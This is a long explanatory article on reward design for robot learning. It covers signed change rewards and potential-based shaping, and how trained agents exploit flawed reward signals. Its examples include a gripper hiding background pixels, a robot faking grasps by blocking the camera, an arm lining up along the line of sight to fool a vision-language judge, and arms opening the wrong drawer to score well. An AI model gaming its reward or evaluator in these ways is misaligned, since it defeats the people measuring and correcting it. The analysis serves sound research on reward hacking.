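(z₁ − z₀) + (z₂ − z₁) + … + (zₙ − zₙ₋₁) = zₙ − z₀

Each value between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these values cancel and only the first and last remain. This is a telescoping sum. If z ends where it started, the total is zero, no matter how z changed in between or how often the arm repeated the cycle.

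*Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) gives the matching formula for a positive-only reward. Over a closed loop, the reward totals half the distance that the measured quantity travels. In the sweep, z travels 4.5 + 9 + 4.5 = 18 columns, so the reward totals nine.

They also tested how this affects learning. Their agent had to cross a small grid through the only gap in a wall, or in a line of lava, while seeing only the squares near it. It earned a reward for reaching the goal and, in some runs, a bonus for reducing its straight-line distance to the goal. When the bonus was positive-only, none of 20 training runs learned the task, and the trained agent went round in loops in almost every test. When the agent also lost reward for moving away, all ten runs with the wall learned, and so did seven of the ten with lava. These results are much better evidence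 for the penalty than the single sentence in which Hertweck and colleagues call it mandatory, although the grid involved no camera reward. The penalty kept the bonus from preventing learning in most runs, but it didn't make the bonus useful, since nine of ten lava runs learned with no bonus.

### What discounting puts back

With a discount factor γ below 1, the cancellation is no longer complete. Suppose the arm raises z by one column and lets it fall back k steps later. It receives a reward of 1 for the rise and a discounted penalty of γᵏ for the fall, leaving a net gain of 1 − γᵏ. With γ = 0.99, the arm keeps 9.6% of the reward if the delay is 10 steps, and half if it is 69 steps, or about three and a half seconds.

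To find out what the agent should do about this, it helps to split each change into two parts. If z is the value now and z′ the value one step later, then:

z′ − z = (γz′ − z) + (1 − γ)z′

With discounting, the first parts telescope. Step by step they give γz₁ − z₀, then γ²z₂ − γz₁, and so on, and everything cancels except −z₀. (Over a long run, the leftover term at the far end shrinks to nothing.) The second parts remain:

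discounted sum of changes = (1 − γ) × (z₁ + γz₂ + γ²z₃ + …) − z₀

Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025) derive the same identity in *Robo-Dopamine* for a reward based on a robot's progress on its task.

The arm cannot affect z₀, the starting value, so only the sum in brackets matters. That sum adds up the values of z rather than its changes. In the running example, the "maximize" target reward is z/63 at every step. The discounted total for "increase", the signed change reward, is therefore one hundredth of the total for "maximize", minus a constant, so the same policies are best for both.

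The factor of one hundredth does not change which policy is best. This fits Hertweck and colleagues' finding that the simulated arm learned to lift about equally well with either scheme.

So the best policy for "increase" moves the average as far right as it can and keeps it there by any available means, including permanently covering the block. If the gripper parks over columns 20 to 28 of the block, only column 29 stays visible, and z stays at 29. If the gripper comes from the left and hides the whole block, z also stays at 29, because the program keeps the last known value. Either way, the arm raises z by 4.5 columns and never has to lower it again.

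This does little harm when the block is on its own. Pushing the block to the right edge of the image earns 34 columns, and covering its left side there adds at most another 4.5. Sweeping is nearly worthless because, with discounting, one left-to-right sweep at full speed earns less than a tenth of a column, and the sweep back loses about as much. Under the penalty, pushing is by far the best way to earn reward, and Hertweck and colleagues' arm did learn to handle the block.

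### When covering the background beats pushing

A problem arises when something else in the picture has the block's colour. Suppose a fixed green strip on the basket fills columns 0 to 9, and the block fills columns 30 to 39 with the same number of green pixels. The strip's average column is 4.5 and the block's is 34.5, so the program computes a joint average of 19.5.

For the "increase" task, the arm can push the block to the right edge, where the block's average is 58.5. This raises the joint average by 12 columns, to (4.5 + 58.5)/2 = 31.5. The arm can instead put its gripper in front of the strip and leave it there. The program then finds only the block, so z rises by 15, to 34.5. The signed change reward doesn't penalize this, because the average never moves back.

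The comparison depends on three quantities. Let f be the background's share of the green pixels, G the distance between the background's average and the block's, and d the distance the block can still travel. Pushing moves only the block's share of the pixels, so it gains (1 − f)d. Covering the background moves the joint average all the way to the block's own average, which gains fG. Covering therefore beats pushing when:

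fG > (1 − f)d

In the example, G is 30 and d is 24, so covering wins once the background has more than 24/54, or 44%, of the green pixels. If a wall stopped the block after 12 columns, the threshold would fall to 12/42, or 29%.

An arm would do better still if it pushed the block to the edge and then covered the strip, which would bring z to 58.5. But an arm that has already learned to cover the strip must first give up 15 columns to go back to the block. Even after a complete push, z stays at 31.5 until the gripper returns to the strip, which is lower than when the arm was only covering it. An agent that learns by trial and error could easily settle for covering the strip.

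The opposite practice task, "decrease", has a similar shortcut. The arm can push the block left until it meets the strip, which lowers the average z from 19.5 to 9.5, but covering the block lowers z to 4.5 because only the strip stays visible. When the scheduler switches between the two tasks, the gripper can alternate between covering the strip and covering the block. This moves z by 30 columns each time, while pushing the block back and forth would move it by only 22. The penalty doesn't prevent this alternation, because it penalizes each policy only for opposite changes during that policy's own task.

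Even a tiny patch of background can offer this second shortcut, but the average jumps towards the patch only when the arm hides almost the whole block, which is hard to find by accident. If the patch holds 1% of the green pixels and the arm hides half the block, the patch's share rises only to about 2%, and the average barely moves. Covering a large strip, by contrast, earns reward from the first few pixels.

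This explanation fits the hiding that Hertweck and colleagues saw once too much of the background matched the block, though they did not test it. A test would have to vary the strip's size and its distance from the block separately. If the condition above is right, a distant strip should lead to hiding at a smaller size than a near one.

### A theorem that protects a different reward

There is a well-known result about adding rewards safely, and it concerns differences much like these. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in the paper that Klassen's slides explain, asked which bonuses a designer can add to a task's reward without changing the best policy. They start with a potential Φ, a function that gives every state of the world a number. The bonus for moving from state s to state s′ is:

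F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Adding such a bonus is called potential-based shaping. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that a policy is best with the bonus if and only if it is best without it. They also proved that any other kind of bonus may make a worse policy look best, unless the designer knows more about the task.

The proof again uses the telescoping sum. The discounted bonuses add up to −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state, so they change every policy's return by the same amount and don't change the policies' ranking. Klassen's version of the proof considers single actions. The bonus lowers the value of every action available in state s by Φ(s), so an agent comparing those actions still picks the same one. The same shift applies to every policy, so a nearly best policy stays nearly best.

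In Klassen's bicycle example, a bonus of 3 for each move to the right made detours increase the total reward. The repaired version gives the four positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9. A move to the right still earns 2, but a move to the left now earns −1 − 3 = −4. One move right and one back earn −2 in total, the same as before the designer added any bonus.

*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) limits the guarantee to tasks that continue forever or end in a state the agent never leaves. Khabibullaev and Dandekar set the potential to zero in such final states, since otherwise different endings would receive different bonuses. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, adds that in the classical result the potential must not change over time. DeepMind's z does not quite meet this condition, because when the gripper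 hides the whole block, z can be 29 or 20, depending on which side the gripper came from. To use z as a potential, a designer would have to count the remembered value as part of the state.

A more basic obstacle is that the theorem covers a term added to a separate task reward, and DeepMind's practice policies had no such reward. For "increase", the change in z was the entire reward. If Hertweck and colleagues had used the exact form, γz′ − z, the discounted total would have been −z₀ for every policy, so pushing the block, hiding it and doing nothing would all have scored the same. The change reward equals the exact form plus (1 − γ)z′, so the practice task's incentive comes entirely from that added term.

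#### What shaping could do for the lifting reward

Hertweck and colleagues mention that sensor rewards can also be added to the main task's reward as a bonus. In that case, potential-based shaping would preserve the main task's optimal behavior if its conditions hold, so an arm that hid pixels could not earn a higher total than one that lifted the block.

The agent might still spend a long time hiding pixels first, because the guarantee covers only the best policy, not behavior during learning. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped agent whose initial action-value estimates already include the potential. Using z as the potential would be like starting the agent with a guess that images with green far to the right are promising. Covering the strip would then look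 more promising than pushing the block to the edge, and only experience of lifting could correct that guess.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar observed a gap of this kind between the theorem and training. Their potential was the negative of the distance to the goal, and stepping into lava ended the episode with a potential of zero, so that step earned a bonus. Halfway to the goal, the bonus was about 0.5, compared with at most 0.12 for a step in the right direction. Stepping into lava is still never the best choice over a whole episode, but during the first 500,000 training steps, 53% of episodes ended in lava with the bonus, compared with 23% without it.

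Tan and colleagues used the exact form on real robots, together with a reward for completing the task. The potential was a visual reward model's estimate of progress, from 0 to 1. In three real-world tasks, the full system succeeded in 85.0% of attempts. Without the exact form, success fell to 41.3%, and the robots tended to reach a nearly finished state and stay there.

Their explanation is that a reward for plain changes in progress favours staying in a safe, fairly good state over a risky attempt to finish. The risk makes stopping short attractive; the identity alone would not, because a finished task has the highest progress. Suppose a robot at 0.9 progress can finish and gain 0.1, but a slip would leave it at 0.5. If we ignore the delay, it should try only if it expects to succeed more than 80% of the time. A separate reward of 1 for finishing makes the attempt worthwhile at much lower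 odds. But the system gives that reward when estimated progress reaches 0.95, so it relies on the same visual model, and shaping cannot correct a mistaken estimate of completion.

### Other ways to reward a change

Another way to turn a measurement into a reward is to reward only a new best value. *Gotta Learn Fast* (Nichol, Pfau and colleagues, 2018) did this for agents learning to play Sonic the Hedgehog games. *Fiatlux* (2026), a benchmark in which a simulated humanoid robot has to replace a light bulb from a ladder, uses the same rule for the robot's height as it climbs, but uses signed changes for the objects it moves. *APEX* (2026), a method for teaching humanoid robots to get onto high platforms, penalises every step that fails to beat the best value so far.

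The table applies these rules, and two hypothetical ones, to the single-block sweep and the green strip. Amounts are in columns, before discounting.

| Rule | One sweep past a still block | Covering the strip | Pushing the block | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive-only | 9, every time | 15 | 12 | Tried and rejected by Hertweck and colleagues |
| Signed change | 0 | 15 | 12 | Hertweck and colleagues; *Fiatlux*, for moving objects |
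| Target ("maximize") | About the same as keeping still | 34.5 per step | 31.5 per step | Hertweck and colleagues |
| Losses count 1.106 times | −0.95 | 15 | 12 | Hypothetical |
| New best value only | 4.5 the first time, then 0 | 15 | 12 | Nichol and colleagues; *Fiatlux*, for climbing |
| Signed change minus a cost per step | 0, minus the cost | 15, minus the cost | 12, minus the cost | Hypothetical for this task |
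| Penalty unless z is a new best | 9 steps without penalty, the first time | 10 steps without penalty | 24 steps without penalty | *APEX* |

Every rule except the last scores covering the strip higher than pushing the block. The rules differ in how they treat changes that reverse, but covering the strip with the gripper never requires a reversal. A program that receives only z ranks 34.5 above 31.5, so a designer who wants to change this ranking has to change the measurement.

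#### A heavier penalty

A positive-only reward gives losses a weight of 0, and a signed reward gives them a weight of 1. A designer could choose a larger weight. To cancel a gain that lasts k steps, the weight must be γ⁻ᵏ, because the penalty arrives k steps after the gain and discounting multiplies it by γᵏ. With γ = 0.99, the weight is 1.106 for a gain that lasts 10 steps and about 7.5 for one that lasts a whole practice period of 200 steps.

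A weight this large would penalize ordinary movement. The arm often has to cross the camera's view to reach the block. If a crossing lowered the average by 4.5 columns and then restored it, the agent would lose 4.5 × 7.5 columns of reward as the average fell and regain only 4.5 as it rose, a net loss of about 29. That is nearly as much as the agent could gain by pushing a lone block to the edge of the image, so it might learn to keep its arm out of view.

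#### Paying only for records

Under the new-best rule, the agent earns each improvement once and loses nothing when it falls back. This helps when progress requires a retreat. In some Sonic levels, the character has to run left before it can continue right, and an average player needs 20 to 30 seconds to get through one such stretch and make up the lost ground. The benchmark's official score penalizes leftward movement, but during training Nichol and colleagues instead rewarded increases in the furthest position reached. They report a "sizable performance boost" but give no figure.

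A robot arm that has to withdraw and go around the block before the next push could benefit in the same way. The rule would also stop the arm from collecting reward by repeated sweeps. The first sweep raises the record to 29 and earns 4.5 columns, and after that the arm earns more only if it raises the average above 29.

The weakness of a new-best rule is that the agent keeps its reward after the gain is gone. *Fiatlux* gives this as the reason for using signed changes when the robot carries the old bulb to a disposal crate. Under a new-best rule, a robot that dropped the bulb just short of the crate would lose almost none of its reward. For climbing, the benchmark handles the loss separately, by penalizing a fall and ending the episode. These are design arguments, not experimental results, since none of the benchmark's released baselines was trained on these rewards and none completed a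 subtask.

In the camera example, the new-best rule makes hiding easier. The gripper needs to cover the strip for only one step to earn the reward for all 15 columns, and it can then move away without losing any of that reward. The rule is also hard to use with DeepMind's shared store of experience. A program can calculate a signed change from two neighbouring steps, whichever policy the arm was following, but a new-best reward also requires the best value up to that point, which may come from a different practice task.

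#### A cost for every step

Many tasks penalize delay. In one of Klassen's grid examples, each step carries a penalty of 1. Khabibullaev and Dandekar reduce the reward for reaching the goal as the agent takes more steps, and Nichol and colleagues add a bonus of 1,000 for completing a level, which shrinks to zero over 4,500 time steps. Such penalties discourage detours when the agent can end the task by succeeding.

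DeepMind's practice tasks ran each policy for 200 steps instead of ending that way, so a fixed penalty per step would reduce the total reward equally whether the arm pushed, hid pixels or did nothing. The penalty would change the comparison only if the arm could stop early, which the real robot could do in one way. To teach the arm not to press too hard, Hertweck and colleagues ended an episode with no reward when the force on the wrist stayed above 20 newtons for more than three steps. If the penalty for each further step exceeded the reward expected from it, the arm could increase its total reward by pressing hard to end the episode.

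*APEX* penalizes every step that doesn't beat the best value so far, and the size of the improvement doesn't matter. This gives the robot a signal at every step without encouraging it to rush. It also explains why this is the only rule in the table that favors pushing. The block can move 24 columns to the right, setting a new record at each one, while the gripper sets only ten records if it covers the strip one column at a time.

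That advantage is easily lost. Hiding any green pixel to the left of the average raises z, so a gripper with a slanted edge could hide the strip a few pixels at a time and set far more than ten records. If the strip is ten pixels high, it contains 100 pixels, and hiding them one by one would avoid the penalty on 100 steps.

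## Can people and vision-language models be misled by where the robot stands?

A designer could replace the colour average with a judge that recognises what is in the picture. A person who sees a gripper covering a green strip would not conclude that the block had moved, and a modern vision-language model, which takes in images and text and answers in text, probably would not either. But both would be judging a flat image, which contains little information about depth, so a robot can appear to have succeeded when its hand is well in front of the object or well behind it.

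### The hand that only seemed to grasp

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained agents on people's judgements instead of a written reward. Christiano, Leike and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, describe the method. A person watches two clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one. A neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. It assigns a reward to every moment of a clip, and the totals R₁ and R₂ give the chance that the person prefers the first clip:

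P(first clip preferred) = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

If two clips have equal total predicted rewards, the predicted chance that a person prefers either one is 50%. A clip with a lead of 2 has an 88% chance. The agent trains on the predicted rewards while people compare new clips of its changing behaviour. People judge less than 1% of what the agent does, and the reward model scores the rest.

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but instead held its hand between the camera and the object, which made it look as if it had a grip. Dharna and colleagues attribute this to people watching the robot from a single viewpoint.

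Even careful evaluators could mistake a hand in front of an object for a hand around it, because the two look much alike from the right angle and a clip of a second or two gives little chance to notice the difference. Christiano and colleagues allowed for mistakes by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers at random. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over many comparisons, but a depth illusion favours the same kind of clip every time. The reward model therefore learns the illusion as though it were a preference, and the agent produces more clips of that kind.

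People could also say that they couldn't compare two clips, but the program then left the pair out of the training data. An evaluator who suspected a false grasp and chose this option would not have affected the reward.

OpenAI dealt with the false grasps by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to estimate. The post does not report how often the robot faked a grasp or how often it succeeded after the lines were added.

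### Why one image leaves depth open

A simple camera model shows what the evaluators were missing. Suppose a point lies a distance X to the right of the camera's central axis and a distance Z in front of the camera. Counting from the centre of the image, it appears at:

column = f × X / Z

Here f is a constant that depends on the lens and the resolution. The row follows the same rule, with height in place of X. If the point moves twice as far away and twice as far off the axis, its column and row stay the same. Every point on the line from the camera through the target therefore lands on the same pixel as the target.

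*AnyviewMeter* (Tu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples from robot work. A gripper approaching its target may move visibly across one camera's image but almost straight along another camera's line of sight. A cube resting on another cube can look similar to a cube standing behind it.

Images contain other clues to depth, such as shadows and apparent size, but these can be faint. Suppose the camera is 1 m from the target, and its 64 pixel columns span 1 m at that distance. A gripper 8 cm wide then covers 5.1 columns. Moving it 10 cm sideways shifts it by 6.4 columns, but moving it 10 cm towards the camera widens it by only about 0.6 columns, to 5.7. To judge the second movement from apparent size, a person or a model has to notice a change about 11 times smaller and also know the gripper's actual size. A higher-resolution camera would enlarge both changes by the same factor.

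This weakness differs from the one in the colour average because a gripper that stops behind its target can leave the target in full view, whereas Hertweck and colleagues' arm had to cover green pixels. As with the covered strip, penalising the opposite change would not help, because the arm can stay where it is.

### An arm that lined up with its target

Three Stanford students tested the idea in a 2025 course project, with the 2017 grasping robot in mind. They used FetchReach, a simulated task in which an arm must bring its gripper to a red target. The reward was a number generated by the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma-3, an open-weight vision-language model from Google. The model received an image of the scene, written instructions and some example images with suitable scores.

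Before training an agent, the students placed the gripper in various positions and compared Gemma-3's score with the gripper's true closeness to the target:

| Where the gripper was placed | Correlation between score and true closeness |
|---|---|
| Across the image, at the target's depth | 0.6 |
| At random positions | 0.1 |
| In front of or behind the target, along the line of sight | −0.2 |

A correlation of 1 would mean the score rose exactly in step with closeness, and 0 would mean no such relation. Even at the best correlation, 0.6, closeness accounts for only 36% of the variation in the score, so Gemma-3's scores were only a rough measure of sideways distance too. Along the line of sight, its scores were slightly higher when the gripper was farther away.

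The students then trained an agent on these scores for about 35 hours and tested it on 100 random targets. More than 80% of the gripper's final positions lay in a narrow corridor that ran from the camera through the target. The gripper came within 0.05 simulator units of the target, the threshold for success, in 7% of trials. The students report a standard deviation of 0.08 units for the corridor. If this measures its side-to-side spread, the gripper often missed sideways too, so errors in depth don't explain every failure.

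The students attribute the result to Gemma-3's weak spatial reasoning, but their instructions could also explain it. In the prompt in their appendix, they asked for the negative distance *in pixels* between the gripper and the target. A gripper anywhere on the camera's line of sight to the target gets the best score by that measure. They also told Gemma-3 that a target missing from the image must be hidden behind the gripper, and that the gripper is then probably close to the target. A judge with perfect depth perception would also have rewarded these positions if it had followed the instructions. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an agent will exploit a score based on one flat view, but it reveals little about how well Gemma-3 would judge depth if asked to.

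The same model did much better on two tasks that don't involve depth. Agents trained on its scores succeeded in 93% of trials in a taxi game played on a grid and in every trial in a small maze. However, both tasks are also simpler than controlling a robot arm.

### Changing the camera between simulations

The students next set the camera to the side in half of their parallel simulations and in front in the other half. Gemma-3 still evaluated one view at a time, but the agent had to learn a single policy that scored well from both views.

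The front and side cameras' lines of sight to the target cross only at the target. If the views are at right angles and the gripper stops 10 cm short of the target along the front camera's line of sight, the front view shows no error and the side view shows the full 10 cm, so the average error is 5 cm. The average is zero only when the gripper is at the target.

With this change, the corridor disappeared, success rose from 7% to 41%, and 95% of attempts ended within 0.12 units of the target. Most attempts still failed, but many were near misses, as one would expect from a judge that was imprecise even about sideways distance.

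This remedy relies on the agent not knowing which camera is in use. An agent that knew could learn two tricks, one for each camera, and line up with the one in use. The students expect that varying the camera will not work in many other settings.

Their evidence is also limited because they trained agents on Gemma-3's scores in only one arm task, and long training times allowed only a few runs. If they trained one agent with the fixed camera and one with the varied cameras, part of the gap between 7% and 41% could be due to chance. The write-up also reports the original success rate as 7% in the results section but 0% in the discussion, and describes correlations of 0.39 and −0.49 as near zero.

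### Stronger models and poor views

Vision-language models have improved a great deal since Gemma-3, and a larger test examined how well newer ones judge a robot's progress when the camera misses something important. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, collected 1,117 videos of real robots attempting everyday tasks, many of them filmed by two or three cameras at once. Annotators marked when each task moved forward or backward, and whether each view showed enough to judge it. Seven general-purpose models scored the robot's progress at one-second intervals.

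Liang and colleagues measured whether the scores rose and fell at the right times. Their measure, Macro-F1, runs from 0 to 1 and gives forward and backward steps equal weight. About 90% of the steps went forward, and a program that always answered "forward" would get 0.474 over the whole collection. The table compares good and poor views of the same robot at the same moments, for four of the seven models:

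| Model | View that shows enough | View that shows too little |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.618 | 0.557 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.560 | 0.531 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.559 | 0.491 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.466 | 0.337 |

The other three models also did worse with the poorer view. But no model came close to a perfect score even with a good view, so missing evidence is only part of the difficulty.

In 22 of the videos, the camera showed nothing of the task. Liang and colleagues gave the models pairs of images from these videos and asked about the change between them. Six of the seven models still reported progress on 55% to 99% of the steps. When the same models received all the images from a video in order, their scores stayed almost constant, which is much more sensible. A designer using such a model as a reward would therefore have to choose the form of the question carefully.

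The models had to answer every question, whereas the 2017 evaluators could report that they could not tell. The test therefore does not show whether these models would recognise a useless view if they were allowed to decline to judge it. It also involved no training on the scores, so it measures how often the models are wrong but not whether a robot would learn to exploit their mistakes.

*PRISM*, by Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), trains simulated robot arms on success labels from a vision-language model. The researchers checked these labels against hand-written rewards for picking, placing, inserting and stacking, giving the model one to five views of each scene. The labels were generally more accurate with more views. The researchers had expected a single view to be hard for the model, as it is for people, because it leaves the objects' positions ambiguous.

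Sun and colleagues also gave the model a person's description of how the objects should overlap in each view, and the model gave a positive label only if every view matched. An arm that wrongly appeared to succeed in one view would therefore get no reward unless it appeared to succeed in the others too. Real arms trained this way succeeded in 27 of 30 trials across three tasks, but in only 6 when the model was instead asked directly about the state of the task. Several views were evidently not enough without a clear description of what each should show.

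*RMTL*, a 2026 paper on long manipulation tasks, combines views more loosely. A vision-language model scores images from six fixed cameras separately, and the agent's reward is the average. In one example, the six scores for the same instant differ substantially. Averaging reduces the influence of any one camera, but an arm that raised its score in one view without lowering the others would still earn a sixth of the increase.

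*SOLE-R1* (2026), which examines why robots fail to learn tasks from model-generated rewards, gives the clearest recent sign that robots benefit from such mistakes. The baseline vision-language models often reported success when the images contradicted it, for example by mistaking a hidden object for a lifted one or a nearby gripper for a grasp. These false successes accounted for 35% to 42% of the failures with the three baselines, and for 9% with SOLE-R1, a model built to reward robots.

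## Do reward models trained on robot videos close the gap?

Gemma-3 and the other general-purpose models were not specially trained to judge robots. In 2026 several groups released visual reward models that were, using tens of thousands to a million recordings. A robot trained on their scores does much better than one trained on scores from a general-purpose model, but it can also learn to perform the right action on the wrong object.

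### What RoboReward and Robometer learn from

RoboReward, released in January 2026, takes a written instruction and a video of a whole attempt and returns a score from 1 (no progress) to 5 (the robot met every requirement). Most robot recordings show successful demonstrations, and a model trained only on successes cannot learn what failure looks like. *RoboReward* therefore turns successes into failures. It keeps a video but changes the instruction, so a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes an example of partial success at putting the pepper on a shelf, or of complete failure to clean the pot. It also cuts videos off before the robot finishes. *RoboReward* fine-tunes two open-weight vision-language models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on about 45,000 examples, which include these and real attempts scored by people.

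Adding the invented failures to the smaller model's training data reduced its average scoring error from 1.45 points to 0.85 on a test set that people had checked.

The team then trained a real arm on the larger model's scores and gave it 20 trials per task. It moved a toy monkey onto a towel in 50% of trials, up from 5% before training, and opened a drawer in 80%, up from 10%. The arm reached 75% and 90% when a person supplied the reward, but only 10% and 45% when the reward came from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model built for robotics.

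*ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) followed in March. It comes from a different group than the one that tested general-purpose models on poor camera views. Its model takes an instruction and eight frames from a video. For each frame, it estimates the robot's progress, from 0 to 1, and the probability that the robot has succeeded. Given two videos, it also predicts which one carries out the instruction better.

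The training data contain more than a million recordings of people and of 21 kinds of robot. For a successful recording, the progress target rises evenly with time, so the frame halfway through gets 0.5. A failed attempt may advance, slip back and stall, so Liang and colleagues used comparisons instead, in which the model sees a failed and a successful attempt at the same instruction and has to pick the successful one. In other pairs, one video belongs to a different instruction and has a progress target of zero. In still others, part of a successful video runs backwards, to teach the model that a robot can undo its progress.

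### Top marks for the wrong object

Liang and colleagues compared RoboReward and Robometer on a real arm that had to take a bowl out of a dish rack on a cluttered table. The reward model's output also determined when each attempt ended, which was when RoboReward's score reached 5 or Robometer's success probability passed 0.6. A false success signal therefore stopped the attempt early and rewarded whatever the arm had just done.

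| Reward model | Correct verdicts of success | False verdicts of success |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward | 6 | 45 |
| Robometer | 18 | 0 |

When RoboReward judged an attempt successful, it was wrong 88% of the time. Liang and colleagues report that it frequently gave the top score when the arm was handling something other than the bowl. The arm's success rate still rose from 20% to 55% with RoboReward, but it reached 85% with Robometer. In a longer task, the arm had to put a toy corn cob in a pot and then cover the pot with a lid. It often dropped the corn near the pot, RoboReward often gave this a score of 5, and the arm moved on to the lid. The success rate stayed at 20% with RoboReward, compared with 70% with Robometer.

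The comparison is slightly unfair to RoboReward. Liang and colleagues used the 4-billion-parameter version to score attempts still in progress, although its developers had trained it to score complete ones. The two rows also come from separate training runs, in which the arm behaved differently. The table does not count successes that either model missed.

### A robot that learned to open the wrong drawer

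Robometer's zero in the last column did not hold on a task with two similar objects. In *CRITICHACK* (October 2026), Luo, Xu and colleagues trained a simulated arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The drawer above it was already slightly open. They counted a wrong-object failure whenever the arm failed the task and pulled the upper drawer more than 20 mm further out.

The arm began with a policy learned from demonstrations, which succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Luo and colleagues then trained copies of this policy on different rewards, with 5,040 attempts in each training run, and tested every copy from the same 512 random seeds. As a control, some copies received the simulator's measurement of how far the middle drawer had opened as their reward.

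| Reward during training | Change in success (points) | Change in wrong-drawer failures (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer's final success probability | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer's progress scores with its stopping rule | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True opening of the middle drawer | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Wrong-drawer failures rose in every run that used a learned reward. The control, which used the true measurement, improved success without a clear rise in these failures, since its +1.6 is well within the margin of error. A designer who tracked only the success rate would have concluded that Robometer was working.

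The stopping rule that made no false verdicts in the bowl task did worse on a separate set of drawer attempts, where it reported success for 73% of the real successes and 89% of the wrong-drawer failures. This is probably because a bowl looks unlike the other things on a table, while two drawers in one cabinet differ mainly in position.

Luo and colleagues checked this by keeping the videos and changing the instruction. When the instruction was to open the top drawer, Robometer's scores averaged 0.75 for attempts that had opened the middle drawer and 0.60 for attempts that had opened the top one, so the wrong drawer scored higher. When the instruction was to pick up a cup, all scores fell to about 0.01. Robometer's score thus depended on the kind of action and hardly at all on which drawer was in the instruction. RoboReward 8B had the same weakness.

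Both teams had trained their models on mismatched instructions, but Robometer's mismatched videos came from different tasks, half of them from different datasets. A model could therefore often detect the mismatch without identifying which of two similar objects the instruction referred to. Luo and colleagues recommend training on harder examples, in which the robot performs the same action on another object in the same scene.

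They also moved the trained policies to a real arm in front of a cabinet of the same dimensions. The arm received no further training. Each condition had 120 trials:

| Policy | Success | Wrong-drawer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| After training on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| After training on the true signal | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The gap of 14.2 points between the last two rows has a 95% interval from about 4 to 25 points, so its size is uncertain. But the behavior clearly carried over from simulation to a real cabinet.

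### Why training favours a failure that scores below success

On the starting policy's attempts, Robometer gave successes an average score of 0.64, slightly higher than the 0.61 it gave wrong-drawer failures. One might expect training to favour the successes over these failures, if only slowly.

What matters is the score of everything else the arm was doing. Many training methods raise the reward while holding the policy close to where it started. The ideal result of such training has a simple form:

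new probability of an attempt ∝ old probability × e^(r/β)

Here r is the attempt's score, and β sets how closely the method keeps the policy to its old behaviour. Most of the starting policy's attempts were other failures, in which the arm achieved little. The published averages imply a mean score of about 0.18 for these. The table applies the formula with β = 0.5, a value chosen for illustration, and assigns every attempt the average score for its outcome.

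| Outcome | Share before | Average score | e^(score/0.5) | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17% | 0.64 | 3.6 | 30% |
| Wrong drawer | 14% | 0.61 | 3.4 | 23% |
| Other failure | 69% | 0.18 | 1.4 | 47% |

Both high-scoring outcomes grow by taking over from the other failures. The order of the top two hardly matters.

According to Luo and colleagues, light training makes an outcome more common when its average score exceeds that of the attempts it competes with. In the drawer task, a wrong-drawer failure can replace any other attempt, so its average score of 0.61 is compared with the overall average of 0.32, which it far exceeds. When they applied the formula to the actual scores instead of averages, it predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-drawer failures by 7.2. Over eight training runs, the measured increases were 10.0 and 10.2 points. An exact match would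 have been surprising, because the formula can only shift probability between things the policy already does, while real training also produces new behaviour.

Harder training can do more damage, because the highest scores then decide the outcome. In a simpler experiment, the policy could only choose which of 24 fixed patterns of random noise to generate its movements from. In one run, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 attempts, while successes fell from 12 to 4.

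### How a good accuracy figure hides the problem

Before using a reward model, a designer would normally check that it separates successes from failures. One common measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. An AUROC of 1 means that every success outscores every failure, and 0.5 means that the model does no better than chance.

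For successes against all failures in the drawer task, Robometer's AUROC was 0.850, which looks good. Against the wrong-drawer failures alone it was 0.539, and against the other failures 0.914. The overall figure is an average of those two, weighted by the number of failures of each kind. Of the starting policy's 424 failures, 72 involved the wrong drawer, or 17%:

0.17 × 0.539 + 0.83 × 0.914 = 0.850

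The wrong-drawer failures are too few to pull the average down much. Yet training increases precisely these failures, because they score well.

In three simulated tasks, the RoboReward team found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy on held-out videos and the success of the robots trained with it. Higher average accuracy is evidently useful, but a designer could pick the more accurate of two models and still get a robot that opens the wrong drawer, if that model scores this particular mistake highly.

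### Predicting the failure before training

The rule about competing attempts needs only the starting policy's scores, so Luo and colleagues could use it to make predictions. They chose a task in which an arm had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube, either blue or a similar red, nearby. The starting policy mostly picked a cube by its position, regardless of which cube was there. Stacking the decoy therefore competed with stacking the target, and the arm would learn to favour whichever position led to higher scores.

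Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made with a cube from the lower of the two positions in the image, regardless of which cube it was. Luo and colleagues do not explain this preference, but they predicted from it that training would increase wrong stacks if the near-red decoy started in the lower position, and would not if the target started there. They also predicted no increase for a third arrangement, with both decoy colours in training, because Robometer scored stacks of the blue cube so low that the scores overall favoured the target's position. They fixed all three predictions before training.

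| Target's starting position | Decoys in training | Prediction for wrong stacks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | Near-red | Increase | 20% | 69% |
| Lower | Near-red | No increase | 18% | 0% |
| Upper | Near-red and blue | No increase | 18% | 0% |

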